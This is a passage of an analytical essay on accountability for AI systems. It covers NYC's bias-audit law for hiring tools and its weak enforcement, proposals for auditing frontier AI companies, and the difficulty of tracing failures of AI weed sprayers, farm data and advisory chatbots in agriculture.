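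The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor must not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. However, DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, so an employer can choose and pay anyone who meets these conditions.

### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined whether job seekers could find the required information. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the students' findings and contacting employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had a report.

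The researchers could not establish that any particular employer had broken the law. An employer for which they found no report may use no automated tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It may have kept its audit private or posted the report somewhere hard to find. It may also have sent its notices by email, which the law permits.

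The definition of a covered tool makes this worse because coverage depends on how much weight an employer gives the tool's score, which outsiders can't see. The same software is covered if its score counts more than any other factor, but generally not if it counts the same as an interview. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether missing evidence is a breach. The study could not determine how many employers used covered tools. If only the 14 employers with reports did, then every employer using them had published an audit. If half of the 267 did, only about 10% had. The study focused on firms that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send later.

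The published results are suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors in a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools they had seen fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that had reported two ratios below 0.8 removed its report before the study began. None of this proves that employers hid bad results, but they had a reason to, because a fine of up to $1,500 a day may cost less than a discrimination lawsuit that relies on the employer's own audit.

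Auditors may also exclude from the reports any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small samples give unreliable ratios. These exclusions removed 20% of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company could account for several. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations concerned the quality and data of the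 bias audits, the auditors' independence and the public posting of results.

Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the 32 companies as publishing audits. The review therefore could not show how many employers should have published an audit but had not. But it does show that the city missed problems even in public documents.

The city relied mainly on complaints but received few. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Rejected applicants also may not know that a tool assessed them, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

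In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The previous city administration had given it no new resources to make up for this. The city's technology office could have supplied expertise, but Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department did not consistently use it.

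*Null Compliance* holds that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it had this power and rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations itself, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These were probably the most useful steps, because they did not depend on applicants noticing a breach.

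Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and was paying closer attention to algorithmic decisions. Other states have chosen different rules. Cunningham and Witt report that Illinois has banned uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect on employees or applicants, but does not require an audit like New York's. A New York employer can comply with Local Law 144 even if its audit produces a bad result. Connecticut will require employers to disclose automated tools from October 2027 but not to audit them, though its courts may consider evidence of bias testing.

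### Which audits change anything

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and examined audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, consultancies and law firms. They looked for consequences of the audits, such as a redesigned product, a recall, a new company policy or a ban. Only some of the audits achieved their intended results, and such consequences were fairly uncommon.

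The review concludes that an audit's effect depends on its design, method and the institutions around it. Hired auditors usually have better access but tend to focus on limiting the company's liability. Auditors without a contract can investigate what worries the people affected, but they struggle to get information and may face retaliation. In both cases, someone has to bring the results to people who can act on them. Most of the academic papers reviewed came from computing conferences, and a company may change a product after an audit for unrelated reasons. The review is therefore better at showing what seems to help than at measuring how much.

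In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. The worst misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, but none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, retested the programs and found that the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. It also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for this group.

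This suggests that naming companies in public helped, though the companies weren't a random sample. The researchers also had unusually favourable conditions, because anyone could use the programs and they had labelled the photographs themselves, so they could count the errors. An outsider who suspects a bank's lending model can't test it by submitting thousands of loan applications.

### Auditing whole systems

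An audit of a model can miss faults in the system around it, as the failure of the benefits agency's summary tool shows. Davis and colleagues searched 4,259 documents, including duplicates, and found 58 publications on audits of more than the model.

Audits in aviation use independent outside auditors, follow a recognised standard and test the whole system for faults. Most of the AI audits compared with them had no independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard. Only about a quarter discussed involving suppliers directly, although suppliers often hold the information an auditor needs. One study set out to audit systems that detect skin cancer but measured only how well their models performed.

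The searches ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, so they probably missed many commercial audits. Even so, the review helps explain why a certificate for a language model is of limited use to the benefits agency. An auditor would have to test the model inside the tool, with real medical files, and watch what case owners do with the summaries. She would need the cooperation of the agency, the software company and the AI company, and any of them could refuse under their current contracts.

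### A proposal for auditing frontier AI companies

Companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier AI companies, create risks that an audit of one product would miss. Somebody might steal a model, or staff might use a dangerous one internally before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the whole company. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

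The proposal has four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Levels in aviation instead depend on how bad a failure would be. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

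Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so even a company with the best audit available today could be deceiving its auditors.

Auditors might inspect a model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions, and could interview staff. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse if those conditions changed. A separate body would set standards for auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much like the American board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

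### Secrecy, payment and scarce expertise

AI companies have good reasons to guard their models. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run it without the company's safeguards, and every auditor with access is another person a thief could bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or having software summarise it for them. They note that financial auditors and potential buyers already see confidential records. These are good ways to give auditors access, but the public would see at most a shortened or redacted report. An auditor who relies on a summary also has to know that the company could not influence what the summary leaves out.

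A company that pays its auditor can replace it with a more lenient one the next year. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts that Andersen's audits had failed to expose.

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared factories that chose and paid their own auditors with factories that got a randomly assigned auditor. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several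 things at once, so it could not isolate the effect of payment. It still shows that better rules can make auditors from the same profession more honest.

Gujarat's method would be hard to copy exactly for AI, because auditors can measure smoke against a legal limit but have few comparable limits for models. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, and there may be few for a given kind of risk. Brundage and colleagues urge companies and governments to explore other ways of paying auditors. In the meantime, they propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

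Those waiting periods would make expertise even scarcer, because many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model have worked for a company that builds them. The proposal would let audit firms pool their specialists and create an accreditation programme, but training enough people will still take years. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or insure against their failures. Those organisations could gain work from the proposal, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

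Secrecy seems the easiest of these problems to solve, because other industries have workable methods. Solving the payment problem needs a law or an agreement among companies, since a company that is alone in accepting a stricter auditor gives its competitors an advantage. The shortage of expertise is a good reason to begin audits with the few companies whose models could do the most damage.

The proposal is weaker on consequences for companies that refuse audits. It relies largely on insurers, investors and government buyers to reward companies that accept them. A company with plenty of money and private customers might decide it can do without those rewards.

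### What companies accept and what the law requires

AI companies already let some outsiders test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have given the research groups METR and Apollo Research access to models before release. But Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When companies do share confidential information, they usually negotiate a private contract and can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessors publish.

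Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks that could spread widely through society. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they look for suitable evaluators and find none. Signing is voluntary, and the evaluators test models rather than audit companies. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

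California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The EU's Digital Services Act is already stricter with very large online platforms and search engines, which must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the same auditor may not audit a company for more than ten years in a row. If the audit is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain what it will change, or why it won't follow a recommendation. It can also be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying rules.

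## Accountability for AI in agriculture

Unlike a search engine query, a field test of a weed detector can't be repeated under the same conditions, because the weeds grow, the light changes, and the farmer may have planted another crop by next spring. This makes it hard for an auditor to establish what went wrong with AI on a farm, even when everyone involved is willing to answer questions.

Farmers use AI for five main purposes. Yield prediction models estimate how much a field will produce, which helps a farmer decide when to harvest and how much to sell in advance. Camera-guided sprayers save herbicide by opening a nozzle only above the weeds they detect. Driverless machines plough, weed or pick fruit. Monitoring systems check cows and chickens for signs of illness. Chatbots answer questions about pests and fertiliser, often for farmers who rarely see an adviser. A bad yield forecast usually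 costs only money, but a driverless tractor can run someone over, and wrong chatbot advice about a pesticide dose can poison the person who mixes the pesticide.

### Fields and seasons unlike the training data

A weed detector learns from photographs of particular crops, soils and weeds, and its developers often test it on photographs from the same collection. *Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection* (2025) reports that a spraying robot's detector found 96.3% of the weeds in its test images after training on 443 images. That is 26 of 27 weeds, so the true rate on similar images could plausibly be as low as 81%. The result doesn't show how well the detector would work on a farm with different weeds or soil.

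Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, tested detectors on seven public collections of weed photographs from maize fields, cotton fields, gardens and elsewhere. One detector averaged 0.603 on images from the collection it was trained on and 0.148 on the other collections. The score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for missed weeds, false alarms and how closely the detector outlines each plant. Training on all seven collections at once helped with several of them but didn't remove the problem. The collections also differ in their cameras and in how people labelled the weeds, so a detector's score should fall much less when it is moved between two similar maize farms.

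Further training on a few images from a new field sometimes makes a weed detector work there. In *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on drone photographs of a soybean field in Mississippi and cotton fields in the same region. A detector trained on the cotton fields scored 57.8 out of 100 on the soybean field, compared with 76.8 for one trained on the soybean field. After further training on 25 labelled soybean images, the cotton detector reached 80.0. The soybean detector scored 7.5 on the cotton fields, and further training on 25 cotton images raised this only to 9.4. A dealer who adjusts a sprayer to a new farm therefore has to test the result.

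A model's accuracy can also drop from one year to another. In *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026), a detector of cowpea flowers scored 76.3% under conditions it had been trained on, but about 65% on images from a different year. A sprayer that passed a test on a farm one spring could therefore do worse on the same farm the next.

### A sprayer that misses four times as many weeds

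Suppose a company sells a camera-guided sprayer that detected 95% of weeds in trials on fields with dark soil. A farmer with pale, stony soil buys one, and it detects only 80% there. On a field with 50,000 weeds, it misses 10,000 instead of 2,500. The surviving weeds compete with the crop and drop seed, so the farmer will have more of them next year.

The farmer, the dealer, the maker and the independent adviser who planned the season's spraying each have part of the explanation.

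| | What they knew | What they controlled | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maker** | All its trial fields had dark soil | The model, its updates and the advertised 95% | Trial results, software versions, driving speeds and camera images |
| **Dealer** | This farm has pale soil | Camera height and sensitivity | The date of installation, but not the settings |
| **Adviser** | Which weeds grow there and how fast they spread | The plan, which dropped the usual second spraying | A written recommendation |
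| **Farmer** | Green patches remained after spraying | Driving speed, time of day and whether to check | A diary of products, doses and dates |

The maker has the most to explain, because it knew how narrow its trials were but advertised 95% without qualification. If its stated intended use had specified soil types, as a medical device's must specify patients, the dealer would have known that this farm was outside it. The dealer knew the farm's soil but didn't know that soil mattered. The adviser trusted the 95% and dropped the second spraying, which would have killed many of the missed weeds. The farmer saw the green patches and could have called somebody.

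When several parties contribute to a failure, each can usually blame another. The maker of a farm machine might say that the farmer drove too fast for its camera. The speed log could show whether that is true, but the maker holds it.

*Artificial intelligence in farming* (Gardezi, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts AI recommendations with advice from a human crop consultant, whom the farmer can question and hold to account. An AI recommendation may combine the work of several companies, and it can be very difficult to tell whose part failed. The paper perhaps makes accountability before AI sound too simple, since farmers were already arguing with seed merchants, chemical companies and contractors about failed crops. But they could usually inspect the seed or the spray nozzle, whereas farmers who use AI can't inspect a model on the maker's server.

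Farmers may also check less once they own a machine that is supposed to be precise. In an interview with Smith in *Precision Agriculture and the Costs of Inaccuracy*, the rural development scholar Oane Visser calls this the "precision trap", in which people trust the technology too much, stop looking for themselves, and notice diseases and other problems too late.

A simple check would have exposed the sprayer's fault. Before the first spraying, the farmer or dealer could mark out small plots across the field containing a total of 200 weeds, then count the survivors two weeks later. If the herbicide kills every weed it hits, about 10 would survive at 95% detection and about 40 at 80%. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large if the plots are spread over the whole field.

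### Why a poor harvest proves so little

If nobody counted the weeds, the farmer might try to prove the harm from the harvest. Suppose the missed weeds reduced the yield by 5%. Yields also differ between comparable fields because of rain, soil and pests, and a standard deviation of 15% would not be unusual. To detect the loss by comparing fields that used the sprayer with fields that didn't, each group would need about

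16 × (15 ÷ 5)² = 144 fields

The 16 is a rounded constant that reflects two common standards: an 80% chance of detecting a real loss (power) and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (significance level).

Very few farms have 288 comparable fields. With ten in each group, the farmer could reliably detect only losses of about 19% or more. Because there is usually one harvest a year, collecting 144 results from each group of ten would take more than 14 years, and by then the maker would have changed the software many times. A failure to find a significant loss therefore doesn't show that the sprayer did no harm, though a maker's lawyer might argue that it does.

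The farmer can do much better by planning the comparison in advance. She could treat one strip of each field with the camera-guided sprayer and spray the next strip in the ordinary way. Neighbouring strips share the same rain and mostly the same soil, so their yields differ less than those of separate fields. If the differences between paired strips had a standard deviation of 5%, about ten fields would be enough to detect a 5% loss. She can't make this comparison if she first suspects the sprayer in August, after the fields have been sprayed.

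In spring 2021, an American institute for AI in food systems interviewed 39 of its own researchers. One said that growers might need a few years to realise that a commercial aerial imaging service was giving them bad results. Interviewees also reported that vendors excused poor performance as normal algorithmic error, which left growers unable to hold anyone accountable. The interviewees were academics talking about commercial products, and no growers or companies took part, so the study describes researchers' views of the problem and doesn't measure how often it happens.

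### Who holds the data

To find out whether the sprayer worked, someone has to combine the maker's camera images with the farmer's observations and harvest records, but each side has reasons to keep its data to itself. The maker wants to protect its technology and may not want to supply evidence against itself. The farmer may worry that a landlord will use the yield records to raise the rent, or that the maker will sell them.

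*Cultivating Accountability in Agricultural AI* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026), an article from the law firm Jones Walker, says that private contracts often determine who may use farm data in the United States. Many of these contracts give suppliers broad rights to collect, combine and sell the data. One of the interviewed researchers described farmers who could buy a harvester only if they agreed to share its data with the manufacturer. *Recommendations for ethical and responsible use of artificial intelligence in digital agriculture* (Dara, Hazrati Fard and Kaur, 2022) cites a study in which 78% of farmers were concerned about companies sharing and selling their data without consent.

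Farmers have some power because developers need records that only farmers have. One interviewee had obtained yields from only about 15 large growers and 150 orchards, a small fraction of the data that growers could provide. Some research funders try to help by requiring scientists to publish their data, but this can frighten growers away and leave the scientists with even less. It would be better to publish results and let an auditor examine the records behind them in confidence.

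### Neighbours, rivers and animals

Suppose the dealer responds to the farmer's complaint by making the sprayer much more sensitive. It detects more weeds but also sprays many harmless plants, and some of the extra herbicide drifts onto a neighbour's tomatoes. The neighbour never signed a contract with the maker and had no say in the setting. She can sue the farmer, but she has to show that the herbicide came from that farm, and the record of when each nozzle opened is on the maker's server.

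Damage to a river is harder still to trace, because small amounts of chemicals from dozens of farms mix in the water. The fish and insects harmed can't file a complaint, so a public agency has to act for them. AI may make the problem worse if many farms use the same fertiliser model, because a small error in it could pollute a whole river basin even if no single farmer applied an amount that looked unusual. However, a shared model also gives investigators one program to examine instead of hundreds of separate decisions.

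Sassano, Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *You're opening Pandora's Box*, asked 67 members of the public what they thought about AI in farming. The Australian researchers held 12 online discussions between August and December 2023, half with city groups and half with groups from farming regions. Each lasted 90 minutes and dealt with imaginary fruit and poultry farms that ran without farmers. Participants worried that a few companies would control farming, and asked who would be responsible for the AI and its data. One said that farmers who rent their machines would be "beholden to them and whatever they charge".

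A poll followed each topic. About 68% agreed that preventing disease justified fully automated poultry farming, but only 33% agreed that animal welfare did, and almost as many disagreed. Some thought machines would spare chickens from cruel workers, while others thought the birds would spend their lives indoors. Sassano and colleagues conclude that Australian opinion is more divided than earlier studies suggested. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 67 people who were better educated than average and mostly had no direct connection to farming. The discussions are more useful as a list of questions companies should expect. None of the poll questions covered who should be held accountable for a failure.

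### Chatbots and farmers with no one to complain to

More than 500 million smallholder farmers need timely advice, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), and public advisory services in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa have far too few staff. A chatbot could reach many of these farmers cheaply. But if it recommends the wrong pesticide and the maize dies, a farmer with one hectare can't realistically sue a software company in another country. She may not know which company made the chatbot. Developers also lack good tests, because the usual methods check facts against sources such as Wikipedia or web searches instead of knowledge that agricultural experts have verified.

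One safeguard is to have a human adviser check a chatbot's answers. *KrishokChat* (2026), a set of test questions and answers for Bengali-language farm chatbots, warns that any system built on it needs human oversight before it gives advice on chemicals or doses.

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for Ghana in which a language model drafts advice on a pest, software checks the draft against rules on approved pesticides and doses, and a government adviser, called an extension officer, reviews it. The researchers tested the system on 1,240 simulated cases, and an AI judge found that 94% of the answers met every rule. The judge had agreed fairly well with human experts in an earlier comparison. The researchers also surveyed 30 extension officers and 36 farmers. They asked the farmers whether they thought the system protected their crops, but didn't measure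 any harvests.

The system also weakens the human check to save time. It stores approved answers and sends them without another review when a new question closely matches an old one and has the same crop, pest and growth stage. In the simulation, about 60% of cases reused a stored answer. An officer who approved a treatment for one farmer could therefore become answerable for its use on hundreds of farms whose cases he never reviewed. If the government later bans a pesticide, somebody has to find and withdraw every stored answer that recommends it.

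*Asking the right question* (Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues, 2026) examines what chatbots' advice leaves out, using test questions designed to expose blind spots, a discussion among experts, and the experience of extension officers. It concludes that the advice often doesn't take into account the circumstances of smallholders, especially women. For instance, a woman who doesn't own her land may be unable to follow advice that would suit the owner. An experienced officer would probably ask who owns the land before recommending anything.

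*Asking the right questions* (Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju) describes a workshop in April 2025 that used the same discussion method. The participants wanted farm chatbots to identify the organisation behind them, give farmers a way to complain, and pass questions about pesticide doses or disease outbreaks to a qualified person. These proposals are sensible, and a complaints channel with someone obliged to respond would give smallholders at least a weak forum. But all 20 participants belonged to the consortium behind the project, which includes research centres, charities and a foundation. They discussed what farmers need but did not test whether farmers would use a complaints channel or benefit from it.

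### Two frameworks for farm AI

Dara and colleagues organise their recommendations under six principles: fairness, transparency, accountability, sustainability, privacy and robustness. They illustrate accountability with a system that advises farmers when to apply fungicide. If a farmer sprays too late, residue may stay on the harvested food and harm the people who eat it. They argue that nobody can establish who is accountable for such an error unless the parties have agreed on their responsibilities beforehand. They also want suppliers to write contracts in plain language, tell farmers when a product uses AI, let them refuse it, and give them their data in a form they can take to a competitor.

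Some of these recommendations are almost requirements already. For example, an inspector can ask a supplier for a farm's records and check whether another company's software can read them. Others, such as reducing harm to the environment, are still principles. None of the recommendations would determine whether an 80% detection rate is good enough.

Researchers from Cambridge, Israel and CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, published another framework in 2022. It deals more with damage that individual farmers may not notice, such as lost biodiversity or a failure that spreads through many farms. The researchers want ecologists and rural anthropologists to help design the systems, and farmers to form cooperatives that control their data. They also propose "digital sandboxes", supervised sites where developers can test new machines before selling them widely.

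Nobody appears to have tested either framework as a whole. The sandboxes would be the easiest part to test. Researchers could compare the faults developers find in a sandbox with the faults farmers report in the first two seasons after a product goes on sale. If most of the serious faults appear only on ordinary farms, the sandbox doesn't resemble those farms closely enough.

### What the law covers

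American pesticide law puts most of the responsibility on the person who sprays. Ramsden and Loring explain that following an AI recommendation doesn't transfer this responsibility to the software's maker. The rule gives regulators someone to question. It is fair when a farmer could have noticed the mistake, but less fair when the machine selects which nozzles to open many times a second.

The law is unclear on whether a farmer can get compensation from the software's maker. American courts traditionally did not treat standalone software as a product, so the strict rules for defective products did not apply. Some judges have recently allowed defective-product claims over software to proceed, including one against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but the parties settled that case in January 2026. Even if a sprayer's software counts as a product, many states limit product claims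 for purely financial losses and leave the buyer to rely on the contract, which may offer little protection. Dara and colleagues cite an agreement in which the tractor maker John Deere had farmers accept that it was not responsible for damage to their crops, land, machines or profits.

The European Union's updated product liability rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They expressly include software and let courts order a company to disclose evidence, but they don't cover damage to property used only for work. If the sprayer ruins a neighbour's private garden, she may have a claim against the maker without proving negligence. The farmer who lost part of a commercial crop has no claim under these rules and has to rely on the contract or national law.

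Safety law for machines has a similar gap. From 20 January 2027, a new EU Machinery Regulation will set requirements for autonomous machines and require outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning. Manufacturers will also have to design pesticide sprayers to hit the target area and limit drift. These rules should help protect people in front of driverless tractors, and perhaps neighbouring crops, but they don't set a minimum share of weeds that a sprayer must detect.

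### Which remedies would help

**Staged trials** by region and season would deal most directly with unfamiliar fields. The maker could first sell its sprayer only for the soils and crops it has tested, and add others after at least two seasons of weed counts, since the evidence from cowpeas suggests that one good year isn't enough. This would delay sales, and farmers in less common conditions would wait longest. The maker could shorten their wait by offering them a cheap trial in which they keep spraying part of the field as usual.

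**Data cooperatives** let farmers pool their records and decide together who may use them. In the United States, the Grower Information Services Cooperative does this, while the Ag Data Coalition stores farmers' data and lets each farmer choose whom to share it with. A large cooperative could collect results from 144 fields with a particular sprayer and 144 without it. But farmers who buy new sprayers may also have better land or more money, which would hide a loss caused by the sprayer, so the cooperative would need to compare similar farms or organise strip trials. It would still lack the camera images unless the sprayer's maker supplied them.

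**Shared machine logs** could fill that gap. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products, including farm machines, a right to the data those products generate, though not to everything a company infers from it. The sprayer could send each day's speeds, settings and software version to both the maker and an organisation the farmer chooses, so that neither side could change the record unnoticed. Because the log would list only the weeds the camera detected, the sprayer should also save a random sample of its images for a person to check for missed weeds.

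**Repair rights** have advanced furthest in the United States. *The Future Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Agriculture* (Carcamo, Gardezi and colleagues) discusses a 2015 Library of Congress decision that allowed people to bypass some software locks. But permission to bypass a lock does little for a farmer who doesn't have the maker's diagnostic software. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reported in July that Deere had agreed to make its diagnostic and repair tools available to owners and independent workshops. The agreement settled a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission and five states, and still needed a judge's approval. Deere would be under supervision for ten years and pay the states $1 million for their costs. In April it had agreed to pay $99 million in a separate case brought by farmers.

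An independent mechanic with those tools could find a loose camera or a jammed valve. She probably couldn't find out why a working camera failed to recognise weeds on pale soil, so repair rights help less with faults in the model. *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reported that the agreement also raised questions about why the government had not gone to trial. In Bovens's terms, the settlement imposed consequences on Deere, but a trial would have made the company answer more questions in public.

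Contract terms could help the farmer with the sprayer most. The maker could promise that the sprayer will detect at least 90% of the weeds on her soil, measured by an agreed count of marked weeds, and pay for a second spraying if it detects fewer. She would then have to prove only that the sprayer missed too many weeds, which takes a few plots and two weeks, not that it reduced her harvest. The maker would also have a financial reason to state where the sprayer works badly.

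A single farmer may not be able to get such a promise, but a cooperative that buys 50 sprayers might. Governments could require similar terms when they subsidise the machines. Ramsden and Loring reported in June that an American farm bill, which had passed the House and was before the Senate, would pay up to 90% of the cost of some precision farming and AI tools and relied on private industry standards to decide which tools qualify. Contract terms would not protect a neighbour or a smallholder who uses a chatbot, because neither is a party to the contract. They need a public agency that accepts complaints and can get the logs.

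### What is peculiar to farming

Most of these difficulties also occur outside agriculture. A bank's lending model can fail in a new district much as the sprayer failed on new soil. The benefits agency also depended on a chain of suppliers that didn't tell it about an important change, and the claimants it refused had no contract with any of them. Poor people often have nowhere to take disputes over credit and public benefits either. Solutions from those fields, such as independent appeals and a duty to announce updates, should therefore need only fairly small changes to work on farms.

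Farming differs from other uses of AI mainly because it depends on seasons and living things. A hospital may see the same condition hundreds of times in a month, while a farmer usually gets one harvest a year, and the weather can easily hide a 5% loss. The harm can also multiply after the machine has stopped. One Palmer amaranth plant, a weed common in American cotton and soybean fields, can produce several hundred thousand seeds, so a sprayer's mistakes in one spring can cost the farmer money for years.

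The sprayer's mistakes are in one respect easier to check than a bank's lending mistakes, because a farmer can go back two weeks after spraying and count the weeds that the machine missed, while a bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.
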